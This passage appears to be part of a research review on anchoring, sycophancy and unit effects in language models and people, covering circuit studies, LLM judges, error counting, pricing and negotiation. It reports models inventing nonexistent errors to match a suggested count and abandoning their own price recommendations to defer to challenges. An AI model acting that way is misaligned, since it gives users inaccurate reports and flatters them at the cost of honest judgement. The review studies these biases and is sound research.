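In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman isolated the anchor's effect more directly. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine lettered options, which included the true value and the question's two anchors. For example, one question had a true answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine came before each question and contained either one of the anchors or, in the control version, a string of X's with the same number of tokens. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

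The researchers measured the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option).

Anchors lowered m on average in all four models. The smallest average drop was 0.12, for low anchors in the Llama base model, which reduces the odds of the correct option against the anchor by 11%. The largest was 7.10, for high anchors in the instruction-tuned Qwen, which divides those odds by about 1,200. Even in that case, the average estimate moved by only a fifth of the range of options. A large drop in m has little effect on the estimate if the correct option was far ahead to begin with, or if neither option was likely.

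They then used attribution patching to search for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for the effect. To test a candidate, they ran the control prompt but replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the anchored run. The score is 1 if the model's preference stayed as it was without the anchor and 0 if it fell to the anchored level. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the best method for selecting connections between components scored 0.92 to 0.97, while selecting whole components by plain attribution patching scored 0.36 to 0.67. So the effect depends more on particular connections than on a few "biased" components, though selecting connections also allows a finer choice.

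The important connections mostly started in the middle and later layers in Qwen, but earlier in Llama. Huang and colleagues found an early effect in a Llama model, so their finding may not apply to other model families.

The models used largely the same circuit for low and high anchors. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were identical, and a circuit found with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones, and vice versa. The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared nearly as many connections (64% to 66%), but their circuits were less interchangeable. With low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the Qwen base model scored 0.917, but substituting the top connections from the instruction-tuned version lowered the score to 0.291. The substitution often worked well for high anchors. A fix that targets particular connections could therefore stop working after further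 training, even if most of those connections remain important.

The effect also depends on the number of answer options. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, low anchors lowered the estimate and high anchors raised it on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two. The circuits are those a model uses to choose a letter from a list that contains the anchor, and a model that writes its own number may use different ones.

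### Attributing the answer to parts of the prompt

Valencia-Clavijo, in *Anchors in the Machine*, left the network intact and removed parts of the prompt instead. The prompt had four fields: an opening scene, a comparison, the question itself and the anchor. For every answer from 0% to 100%, he computed the log-probability under all 16 combinations of fields. The anchor's Banzhaf value for an answer is its average contribution over the eight combinations of the other fields:

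β = ⅛ × the sum of [log P(answer | fields S and anchor) − log P(answer | fields S)] over all S.

A value of 0.69 means that adding the anchor roughly doubles the probability of that answer. High anchors that raised the estimate did not always have a higher average value than low ones, as they should if anchoring worked simply by giving the anchor field more influence. The shift in the estimate and the average value agreed best in Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, and less well in GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and Falcon-RW-1B.

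The mismatch could arise if a high anchor raised the probability of all 101 percentages as continuations of the text by the same factor. The anchor's average Banzhaf value would then rise, but the relative probabilities of the answers would stay the same. Also, half of the combinations omit the question, so the method partly measures how models continue unnatural fragments. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim to have identified an internal mechanism.

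### Suppressing attention heads in a negotiation

In *LLMにおけるアンカリング効果の機械論的理解と軽減* ("Mechanistic understanding and mitigation of the anchoring effect in LLMs"), Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce anchoring by changing the network. They had two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct negotiate a price, one as seller and one as buyer. For each of the model's 2,560 attention heads, they compared the weight given to the seller's opening price with that given to the buyer's target price. They then selected the ten heads whose attention shifted furthest away from the opening price when a prompt warned the buyer about anchoring, and reduced their output to 1% in the buyer.

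They scored each result as

(buyer's maximum price − agreed price) ÷ (buyer's maximum price − target price),

so that 1 means the buyer got the target price and a negative score means the buyer exceeded the maximum. The table gives the averages over 130 scenarios that the researchers had not used for selecting the heads.

| Buyer | Ordinary negotiation | Seller told to use anchoring | Same, with buyer warned |
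|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.09 | −0.55 | −0.34 |
| Ten random heads suppressed | −0.10 | −0.56 | −0.35 |
| Ten selected heads suppressed | −0.03 | −0.42 | −0.26 |

With a target of $80 and a maximum of $100, the unchanged buyer would pay the anchoring seller $111, and the altered buyer about $108. Scores on general tests of knowledge and conversation hardly changed, so the heads do not seem essential for other tasks.

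The random heads are a useful control, but the effect is small. The altered buyer also did slightly better in ordinary negotiations, so the damage from the seller's tactic, measured as the difference between the first two columns, fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. Some of that general improvement may itself come from reduced anchoring, since an ordinary seller also opens with a price. The scores vary widely between scenarios, with a spread of about 0.6, and Takenami and colleagues give no significance test. Unlike an irrelevant anchor, an opening price also gives the buyer some information about what the seller might accept.

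### What the internal evidence says about the human theories

In a transformer, information moves between token positions only through attention, so an earlier number can affect the answer only through attention. Finding that attention heads are involved is therefore not evidence for any particular theory of anchoring.

The circuit results fit priming best. A slot-machine number changed the models' preferences without any comparison that might prompt a search for matching facts, and the models processed low and high anchors through mostly the same connections. A mechanism that makes any recently seen number more likely would produce both results. But because the anchor was one of the nine options, the models may have just favoured an exact match. Separating copying from priming would require checking whether options close to the anchor also gained probability.

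Huang and colleagues see a partial parallel with selective recall, since the words "higher" and "lower" affect the answer. But selective recall requires the anchor to change which facts the model retrieves, and none of these experiments measured that. None of the patching studies tested scale distortion by using different units for the anchor and the answer. More certain models resist anchors more, but this doesn't show which process is at work, because a firm prior answer limits the effect of all of them.

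If a model adjusts away from the anchor in its written reasoning, longer reasoning should reduce anchoring. Kraishan tested four reasoning models and found that bias did not reliably decline in any of them as the number of reasoning tokens increased, although DeepSeek-R1's averages ranged from about 700 to 2,800 tokens. This does not refute the adjustment account, because the analysis combined anchoring with five other biases and longer reasoning may only elaborate on the anchor. Kraishan also instructed models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. If anchoring were simple priming, this repetition should increase it. Anchoring instead fell in all five scenarios, but with so few scenarios the decrease was not quite significant (p = 0.057).

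The studies of model internals all used older models with at most 32 billion parameters. The differences between Qwen and Llama, and between base and instruction-tuned versions, make it risky to assume that a frontier model has the same circuits. An anchor can also influence a frontier model's answer through its written reasoning, and patching at a single answer position would miss much of this. Outside researchers cannot patch models whose weights are private, but they could repeat these experiments on larger open-weight models.

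### Does the model hold an estimate before the question?

An anchor may push an estimate the model already has away from its proper value, as the word "distort" suggests, or the model may construct its estimate only in response to the prompt, using the anchor as one input. Economists and psychologists have had a similar dispute about how people value things. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes an economic tradition that assumes preferences already exist and a newer approach that holds that people construct them during the task, and says most researchers take a position in between.

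In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one of the products. The 20% of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They apparently knew which product they valued more without having a fixed dollar value in mind.

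In a second experiment, students named the payment they would require to listen to an unpleasant sound again. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents and 44 cents for those who had considered no offer. They had all heard the sound, so a lack of information about it cannot explain the difference. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable values, that an arbitrary influence can determine their first choice within that range, and that they then keep later choices consistent with the first.

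Some evidence suggests that models have an estimate before they write it down. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained small networks to read Llama-2-7B's forecast for a time series from its activations before it produced a digit. The networks recovered the forecast's order of magnitude with over 90% accuracy, and also how widely the model's forecasts would vary. But the model had already processed the whole prompt, so the estimate may not have existed before the question, and an anchor in the prompt could have helped to form it.

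The model most clearly constructs its estimate when asked in the case of Bose's invented commodities, because it can't have stored anything about them. For a well-known height or date, the model is more naturally described as holding the answer, or at least a strong tendency to produce it. Forecasts such as next year's inflation rate fall in between, because the model has learned a lot about the subject but not the figure itself.

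To test whether an anchor distorts an estimate the model has already formed, researchers could train a probe to read the model's estimates from its activations on prompts without anchors, then apply it to prompts with anchors. If the probe still found the original estimate in the middle layers while the written answer moved, the model would have an estimate that the anchor overrides in later layers. If the probe's reading moved with the anchor from the start, it would be more accurate to say that the model constructs its estimate using the anchor. The circuit study does not settle this, because its unanchored activations came from a separate run.

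If the anchor overrides an estimate the model already has, a better elicitation procedure might recover that estimate. If the model instead constructs its estimate from the prompt, removing the anchor gives the answer to a different prompt. That answer may be more accurate, but it is not the model's "true" opinion.

The human experiments are also a reason to be cautious about consistent answers within a single conversation. Once a model has written a number, that number becomes part of the input for its later answers. A model that gives an arbitrary 30% for one risk may then give higher and lower figures for related risks that look sensible, much as the students ranked the keyboard above the trackball at almost any price level. Asking each question in a fresh session, as Andrews and Sarkar did, removes this source of agreement, so any remaining coherence must come from what the model has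 learned or from what the prompts have in common.

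## Sample answers, earlier scores and suggested values

People who ask a model for a number often supply an anchor without meaning to. Their prompt may contain a sample answer that shows the required format, a few worked examples, an expected number of errors, the score from an earlier review or a price that a manager has in mind. These numbers can affect the answer in different ways. A sample answer has the same form as the reply and often comes shortly before it, so the model may copy it. Telling the model that a text has exactly five errors is also, in effect, an instruction to list five. An earlier score or a manager's price is a claim about the quantity, so it is reasonable to give it some weight. If the user objects to an answer and names another figure, the model may give way simply because the user seems to want a different answer.

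### Format lines and worked examples

Prompts that ask for a confidence score usually show what the reply should look like. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two answers was better and how confident they were. Their sample outputs give a confidence of 30 or 50 on a 0–100 scale, and 0.3 on a 0–1 scale. One prompt asks for a score from 0 to 100 but gives "Confidence: 0.85" as its example. The sample value is 0.83 in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), and 5 on a 1–10 scale in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026). A model can legitimately learn from a sample value whether to write a whole number or a decimal, but the sample contains no information about whether a particular answer is correct, so any pull towards it is an error.

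The size of this pull is unknown, because no published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to change only the sample value. Radharapu and colleagues compared several prompts, but they changed other wording along with the sample value. One prompt invited the model to mention uncertainty in its reasoning, asked how likely the answer was to be correct and showed a sample value of 50. Another left out the invitation, asked how confident the model was and showed a sample value of 30. Llama 70B was better calibrated with the first prompt, scoring 0.145 rather than 0.178 on a measure of accumulated miscalibration where 0 is perfect. The researchers attribute the improvement to the invitation to mention uncertainty, but the different sample value may have contributed.

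A clean test of a sample value's effect would send the same prompt with a sample value of 30, with 80 and with a neutral placeholder, keeping the format the same because it also affects answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models for single words, such as the name of a tree. Requesting answers in JSON significantly shifted 53% of the models' stable answers from ordinary chat, although the request contained no sample word.

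In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues showed that GPT-3 favoured answers that appeared often among the worked examples or close to the end of the prompt. To correct for this, they replaced the question with empty content such as "N/A", recorded the model's answer probabilities, and divided the probabilities for real questions by them. For example, if the model gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 for both the empty question and a real film review, the correction makes the two answers equally likely, because the review hasn't changed the probabilities. GPT-3 was a base model, and the answers were mostly labels rather than estimates. Radharapu and colleagues point out that the correction needs the probabilities of a single answer token, so it doesn't suit models that reason before giving a verdict.

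Scored examples cause a similar problem when a model grades other models' work. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first noticed this by chance. After they added one example of a 4-point response to the prompt of a model that graded a financial assistant, the scores of unrelated responses changed. They then had five models grade responses from 1 to 5, with or without a reference answer labelled with its score. When the label was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give scores close to it.

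A scored example is legitimate evidence of how strictly to grade, which is why examiners give such examples to human markers, so a change in scores can be an improvement. Adding a reference answer worth 5 points changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the model and dataset, and produced some of the best agreement with human graders. Li and colleagues wrote a different reference text for each score, so their results don't separate the effect of the score label from the effect of the text. Separating them would require labelling the same text 3 in one prompt and 4 in another.

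### An expected number of errors

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages with three to seven language errors each. One prompt asked only whether the text had errors. Others stated an exact number of errors, which was either the true count, two more or two fewer. The table shows how far each model's count was from the truth without a suggestion, how much it rose when the suggested count rose by four, and the resulting anchoring index.

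| Model | Average miscount without a suggestion | Rise in reported errors | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | 3.74 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | 3.28 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | 3.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −2.8 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The GPT and Claude models repeated the inflated count exactly in 93% to 100% of cases. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error without a suggested count. When told there were six, it reported the same error and five false ones, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. The Gemini models barely responded to the suggestion, but they reported too few errors under every prompt, so their low index is weak evidence of good judgement.

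These results matter for evaluations that compare only the number of errors. Yang's count score for a passage works out as

2 × min(reported, true) ÷ (reported + true),

so a model that reports four imaginary errors in a passage with four real ones gets a perfect 1. Stating the true count raised GPT-5.4's count score from 0.58 to 0.99, while a score for finding the right errors stayed near 0.20. For GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, that second score was highest when the suggested count was too low. It gives more weight to avoiding false reports than to finding every error, which may explain why a shorter list helped.

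An accurate error count can be useful information. In a 2024 competition on correcting clinical notes, each note had at most one error, and the prompt for a GPT-4 baseline stated this rule. Yang's suggested counts were often false, but the prompt presented them as fact and instructed the model to find that many errors. The high indices could therefore come just as easily from the model following the instruction as from anchoring, and Yang does not claim to separate the two.

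### Earlier scores in a judge's prompt

Companies also use models as judges that approve a text or send it back for revision. When the revised text returns, the software may include the earlier score in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes the new score. Eight models graded the same 20 texts under three conditions, on a scale from 0 to 5 with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The baseline prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. A second version added that the text was a revision. The "anchored" version also gave the attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

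The table compares the anchored version with the baseline. The intervals reflect how much the result depends on the choice of texts.

| Model | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
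| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, two of them only slightly. These figures measure the effect of the whole block of added text. A judge could mark a text down because it had needed several attempts, or because any prior score below 4 implies that an earlier reviewer had rejected it. Subtracting the revision-only condition doesn't isolate the effect of the score either, because the anchored version also adds the attempt number.

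Comparing different prior scores within the anchored version comes closer to isolating the number's effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this for GPT-4.1 on one summary, with prior scores from 1.0 to 3.9 and the attempt number fixed. The new score rose by 0.27 for each additional point of prior score, an anchoring index of about 0.27. When they told the model to disregard the metadata, this slope fell to almost 0, but the average score was still 0.46 below the baseline, so the penalty for having a history remained. Asking for step-by-step analysis made both effects larger.

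On a creative-writing text, the size of the prior score seemed to matter much less. The probability that GPT-4.1's score began with a 5 fell from 0.93 to 0 when the metadata appeared, with little difference between prior scores. This measure could miss a small shift toward the prior score, because two scores that begin with 4 can still differ after the decimal point. Each test covered only one model and one text. The experiment had no prior scores above 4, so it can't show whether higher ones would raise the new score.

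It is debatable how much of the shift is an error. The prior scores were random, but the prompt presented them as genuine, and a human reviewer might well take a colleague's low score into account. But the score was for an earlier attempt, and the judge could read the current text. If a system relies on the judge for an independent second opinion, showing it the first score defeats that purpose.

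Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect with labels instead of numbers. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 marketing messages that another classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it did not see the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included that label and other metadata. On a separate set that the classifier had labelled correctly, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers supplied a false label. A warning prevented this drop. Every label shown was wrong, so the experiment did not measure how much correct labels help.

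### Suggested prices and "Are you sure?"

Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, varied a suggested price and its source separately. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to price a premium T-shirt, given its costs, target margin and competitors' prices. Without a suggestion, the average recommendation was $63.71 from Haiku and $56.97 from Mini. They then added a sentence saying that an intern, a manager, the consulting firm McKinsey or another source had suggested a certain price. This sentence came either before the model's first recommendation or after it, in a challenge that began by asking whether the model was sure. The table averages over seven sources.

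| Suggested price (Haiku / Mini) | Haiku: average shift, suggestion first | Haiku: exact adoption, suggestion first / after one challenge | Mini: average shift, suggestion first | Mini: exact adoption, suggestion first / after one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.91 | 0% / 0% | −$5.26 | 0% / 0% |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | 2.9% / 83.5% | −$8.30 | 0% / 0% |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | 23.2% / 99.6% | −$4.51 | 4.9% / 25.9% |
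| $65 / $58 | +$0.49 | 43.4% / 99.8% | +$3.55 | 51.8% / 65.6% |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | 14.8% / 97.5% | +$11.42 | 7.0% / 32.1% |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | 0.1% / 63.6% | +$17.76 | 0.7% / 0.8% |
| $160 / $160 | +$5.20 | 0% / 12.6% | +$12.74 | 0% / 0% |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | +$0.48 | 0% / 0% | +$5.55 | 0% / 0% |

When the suggestion came first, both models gave less weight to implausible prices. The average shifts between the moderately low and high suggestions ($52 and $78 for Haiku, $47 and $70 for Mini) imply an anchoring index of 0.45 for Haiku and 0.69 for Mini. A suggestion of $1,000 hardly affected Haiku. An adviser who treats a suggestion as evidence would also discount absurd prices, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the models made a mistake.

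The source of the suggestion also mattered. The same suggestion of $52 lowered Haiku's average by $2.66 when it came from an intern and by $7.92 when it came from McKinsey. But a suggestion of $70 raised Mini's average by about $11 to $12 whatever the source. If Mini had fully agreed with a suggestion of $58, its average would have risen by $1.03. Instead it rose by $3.55, and by $6.07 when the suggestion came from an intern, so the added sentence evidently did something other than draw the price towards $58.

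The challenge had a much larger effect on Haiku. In one conversation, it first recommended $48 as a competitive price. After the researchers asked whether it was sure and mentioned an intern's suggestion of $160, it recommended $160, now arguing that the shirt belonged in the luxury category. After five increasingly assertive rounds, 83.4% of Haiku's conversations ended at $160, but only 13.0% at $10, which is below the cost of making the shirt. Mini never adopted either price.

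Cohen and Hage-Youssef attribute the sudden changes to a single "Are you sure?", but their challenge always repeated the suggested price and its source. They did not test the question alone, which might have led Haiku to keep its price or give a different one. The challenge also differed from the earlier suggestion in wording and came at the end of the prompt, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the challenge, the phrase "in fact" and the number's position at the end.

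### Opening offers in negotiations

A seller can deliberately use the first price as an anchor. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by having two copies of a model negotiate over goods from classified advertisements, 322 times per condition, with some sellers told to open above their target price. On the same scale as before, where 1 means that the buyer pays the target price and 0 the maximum price, the buyer's average score fell by about 0.4 to 0.6 for GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Warning the buyer recovered between 0.06 and 0.20 of this loss.

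The results for reasoning models are mixed. Qwen2.5 lost 0.41 as a buyer, while QwQ, a reasoning model developed from it, lost 0.26 without a warning and nothing with one. OpenAI's o1 lost 0.40, about as much as GPT-4o, and did better than GPT-4o only when it was warned about the tactic. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would bargain.

A seller's higher opening price can raise the final price without changing the buyer's estimate of the item's value. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), models tended to split the difference between the two latest offers. If a buyer offers $60, the midpoint is $80 when the seller opens at $100, and $100 when the seller opens at $140. This bargaining rule alone gives an anchoring index of 0.5.

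The instruction to the seller may also affect more than the opening price. In one of Takenami and colleagues' examples, an apartment seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150 in the ordinary negotiation, but opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450 with the instruction. The opening price rose by $200 and the final price by $300, which gives an index of 1.5. A pull towards the anchor can't easily explain an index that high, so the seller probably also conceded less in later rounds, or chance played a part.

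### Telling anchoring from deference

Anchoring requires only that a number is present. Deference means moving an estimate towards a figure because of who supports it or because the user appears to want it. A manager's suggested price can cause both, and it is also evidence that deserves some weight.

When a number that nobody has asserted shifts a model's estimate, the shift can show anchoring rather than deference. Like the slot-machine experiments, *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) tested this. It printed numbers from 0 to 10 on 700 images and asked six vision-language models to score the images, and the printed numbers shifted the scores. A model might still mistake a printed "8" for somebody's rating, so labelling the number as random would make the test stricter.

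Haiku's response to the challenge looks more like deference than anchoring. The conversation by then contained both Haiku's first recommendation and the new price, so simple anchoring would predict a compromise between them. Instead, when the suggested price was $100 or $160, Haiku's answers formed two groups, one exactly at that price and one near the original recommendation. The source of the suggestion also mattered little at moderate prices. At $52, Haiku adopted an intern's suggestion 99.0% of the time and McKinsey's 100%, which is hard to justify as weighing evidence.

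Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked their sources in the same order as the later versions did. Giving up an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. Models may therefore learn from ordinary text to give more weight to a claim from McKinsey than to one from an intern, while the tendency to yield to objections mostly comes from later training.

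Certainty may also help to separate them. In Yao and colleagues' study, when an objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained models abandoned answers they were certain of as often as answers they were unsure of. In Owusu and Feldman's experiment, by contrast, random numbers influenced models less when the models were more certain. If the same model showed both patterns on the same questions, that would be strong evidence for two distinct processes.

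The pricing experiment could separate the effects with four follow-ups to the same first recommendation. One would ask only "Are you sure?", and another would add a price from a random-number generator. A third would attribute that price to McKinsey, and a fourth would say that the user finds the recommendation too low, without naming a figure. If answers moved closer to the random price than they did after the bare question, that would be anchoring. Any further movement toward the price when it was attributed to McKinsey would show how much the source affects the answers, whether through trust or deference to authority. An increase after the complaint could not be anchoring on a suggested price, because the user would not have supplied one.

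## The same quantity in different units

When a project manager asks for an estimate in workdays instead of hours, the change adds no figure to the question and apparently no information about the project, so the two answers should differ only by the conversion factor. People's answers often differ by more than that, and the excess is the unit effect. Experiments have measured it in people in several settings, but most of the evidence on language models concerns how well they convert between units, which is a different problem.

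### Units in human judgement

In *Is 7300 m equal to 7.3 km?*, Wong and Kwong (2000) showed participants the same distance as an anchor, written as either 7,300 m or 7.3 km. Those who saw 7,300 m gave higher numerical estimates afterwards. In a second experiment, 228 could act as a high or a low anchor, depending on the size of the number the question called for. Wong and Kwong conclude that people hold an anchor in short-term memory as a bare number with a label attached.

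Bare numbers also affect how people compare options. A nine-year warranty is 29% longer than a seven-year one in any unit, but the difference is 2 in years and 24 in months. Briers, Pandelaere and Lembregts (2011), in *How to make a 29% increase look bigger*, found that such differences look larger in the smaller unit, which makes consumers more likely to switch to the better option. For example, more people chose a healthy snack when they saw its energy content in kilojoules rather than kilocalories. Reminding participants of the other unit removed the effect, so people apparently can convert between units but don't think to.

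In these experiments, people read a quantity that someone else had stated, but the unit also matters when people supply the number themselves. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, found that trial judges imposed shorter sentences when they set them in months rather than years. For the same hypothetical crimes, the average was 66 months (5.5 years) when judges used months and 9.7 years when they used years.

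Jørgensen (2015), in *The Effect of the Time Unit on Software Development Effort Estimates*, had 22 experienced project managers estimate a software project in either work-hours or workdays. Those who answered in workdays also stated how many hours they counted as a workday. The average estimate was 84.5 hours in the work-hours group and 266 hours in the workdays group. The medians were much closer, at 77 and 115 hours, so a few very high estimates must have raised the workdays average. The difference between the averages was not quite significant (one-sided p = 0.06). Jørgensen excluded two managers from the work-hours group because they had really estimated in larger units. He notes that counting theirs as workday estimates would have widened the gap, so their estimates were probably high, and keeping them in the work-hours group would have narrowed it.

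In an earlier pilot in the same paper, only ten people estimated the time needed to fold an origami figure, and the two groups' averages were 142 and 924 seconds. In the text, the higher average belongs to the group that answered in seconds, but this must be a mistake, because Jørgensen treats the result as confirming that estimates in seconds are lower.

*Unit effects in software project effort estimation* (Jørgensen, 2016) provides better evidence from a larger experiment, in which 74 software professionals estimated two tasks. Those who answered in work-hours put the tasks at 45 and 224 hours, while those who answered in workdays gave the equivalent of 88 and 335 hours. Jørgensen again concludes that work-hours produce lower estimates than workdays.

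These results involve different units, so the ratios between the estimates are hard to compare directly. A logarithmic index like the one for anchoring solves this:

unit index = ln(estimate in larger unit ÷ estimate in smaller unit) ÷ ln(conversion factor),

with both estimates first converted to the same unit. An index of 0 means that the unit made no difference. An index of 1 means that people gave the same number whatever the unit, such as "10" for both hours and workdays.

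| Estimate | Asked in smaller unit | Asked in larger unit, converted | Ratio | Unit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origami figure (averages) | 142 seconds | 924 seconds | 6.5 | 0.46 |
| Software project (medians) | 77 hours | 115 hours | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| Smaller software task | 45 hours | 88 hours | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Larger software task | 224 hours | 335 hours | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Prison sentence (averages) | 5.5 years | 9.7 years | 1.8 | 0.23 |

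The calculation uses 6.6 hours per workday for the project managers, which follows from their medians, and assumes 7.5 for the two software tasks. The index is between 0.20 and 0.33 except in the tiny origami pilot. People adjusted for most, but not all, of the change in unit.

A unit effect alone doesn't show which unit gives the better estimate. Seven companies built a slightly extended version of the project that the 22 managers estimated, taking about 50 to 500 hours, with a median of about 200. Both groups' median estimates were lower, so the larger unit came closer. The origami figure took other students about 280 seconds. Estimates in seconds were too low on average, and those in minutes were far too high.

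### Attention to the number and inference from the unit

Jørgensen attributes the effect mainly to two mechanisms. One is numerosity, the tendency to judge a quantity by its number alone, without regard to the unit. The other is unitosity, an inference from the choice of unit. People rarely ask how many months a job will take unless they think it is big, so the unit is a clue to the answer they expect.

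When someone reads a stated quantity, the two mechanisms have opposite effects. Forty hours is the same amount of work as five eight-hour days, but "40 hours" will seem longer to a reader who attends to the number, and "5 days" will seem longer to one who attends to the unit.

When someone has to supply the number, the number and the unit shift the estimate in the same direction. Suppose a job feels like a full week's work. In hours, 40 looks like a lot, so a person influenced by the number may settle on 30. In days, 5 looks modest, and the same person may go up to 6. A person influenced by the unit will also give a higher answer in days, because being asked for days suggests that the job takes several. Either effect would therefore make estimates in hours lower, as Jørgensen found, so the difference alone can't show which one caused it.

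Whether the shift is an error depends on the mechanism behind it. Inferring the size of a job from the unit can be reasonable, because the questioner usually had a reason for choosing that unit. Sher and McKenzie defend some framing effects on the same grounds. Lowering an estimate because the number 40 seems large is never justified.

Jørgensen considers two other influences. Larger units may encourage more abstract thinking, which could raise estimates for simple tasks and lower them for complex ones. An unfamiliar unit may make estimating feel harder, and so make the task seem harder. He expects both influences to be weak, because several attempts to find significant effects of this kind in software estimates had failed.

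Asking how much work fits in a given time, instead of how much time the work will take, affects estimates more than changing the unit does. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked about half of 54 employees of a web-development company how many hours a project would take. The other group first estimated how many of the listed requirements the company could complete in 30 hours, and then how long the remaining work would take. The median totals were 220 hours for the first group and 85 for the second. The second group allowed about 10 hours per requirement for the first 30 hours of work and 13 for the rest, while the first group allowed 28. When the study was repeated with different professionals, the medians were 200 and 120 hours, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

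Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik consider this a form of anchoring on the 30 hours. It is not a unit effect, since both versions of the question use hours. In a related experiment, students thought they could read four pages in five minutes but only ten in thirty, which is less than half the pace. Changing the unit made no difference, though. Students expected to read about nine pages both in "half an hour" and in "30 minutes". A fair test of units must therefore keep the direction of the question the same.

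### How models compare and convert quantities

Language models also respond to the number and the unit separately, at least when they compare two stated quantities. Sasaki and colleagues described each comparison by two differences on a base-10 logarithmic scale. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals differ by log 110 − log 1.2 = 1.96, which favours 110 cm, and the units differ by log 0.01 − log 1 = −2, which favours 1.2 m. The sum is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

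A model that converted exactly would follow the sum. The researchers tested how well the sum and two cruder cues, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, predicted the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base for metric lengths. Across all pairs, the sum explained 69% of the variation, while the two cues together explained 82%. When the two lengths differed by a factor of about 1.6 or less, the figures were 2% and 76%. The sum was bound to do poorly on these pairs because it hardly varies among them, but the preferences of a model that converted exactly would not depend so heavily on the two cues.

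Sasaki and colleagues then altered the model's activations during one comparison, inserting the numeral difference from a second comparison and the unit difference from a third. The model's choices followed the inserted values more reliably than when the researchers inserted the two lengths on a common scale. The numeral and unit cues therefore influence the choice.

This only partly resembles the two human mechanisms. In this task the unit is part of the quantity's meaning, whereas a person who hears "workdays" also infers what the questioner expects. The seven models had 4 to 32 billion parameters and gave short answers without reasoning.

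A model can also give a fact accurately in one unit and inaccurately in another. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park et al., 2025) asked seven open models for GDP per capita in 112 currencies, food prices in ten units of weight and distances between cities in ten units of length. When free to choose the unit, the models gave food prices per kilogram or per pound depending on the country, and GDP mostly in US dollars. The study then prescribed the unit and scored the answers as 100 minus the average percentage error, with each error capped at 100%. The models' usual unit gave the best score in 28 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset. In countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on prices per kilogram but only 29 on prices per pound.

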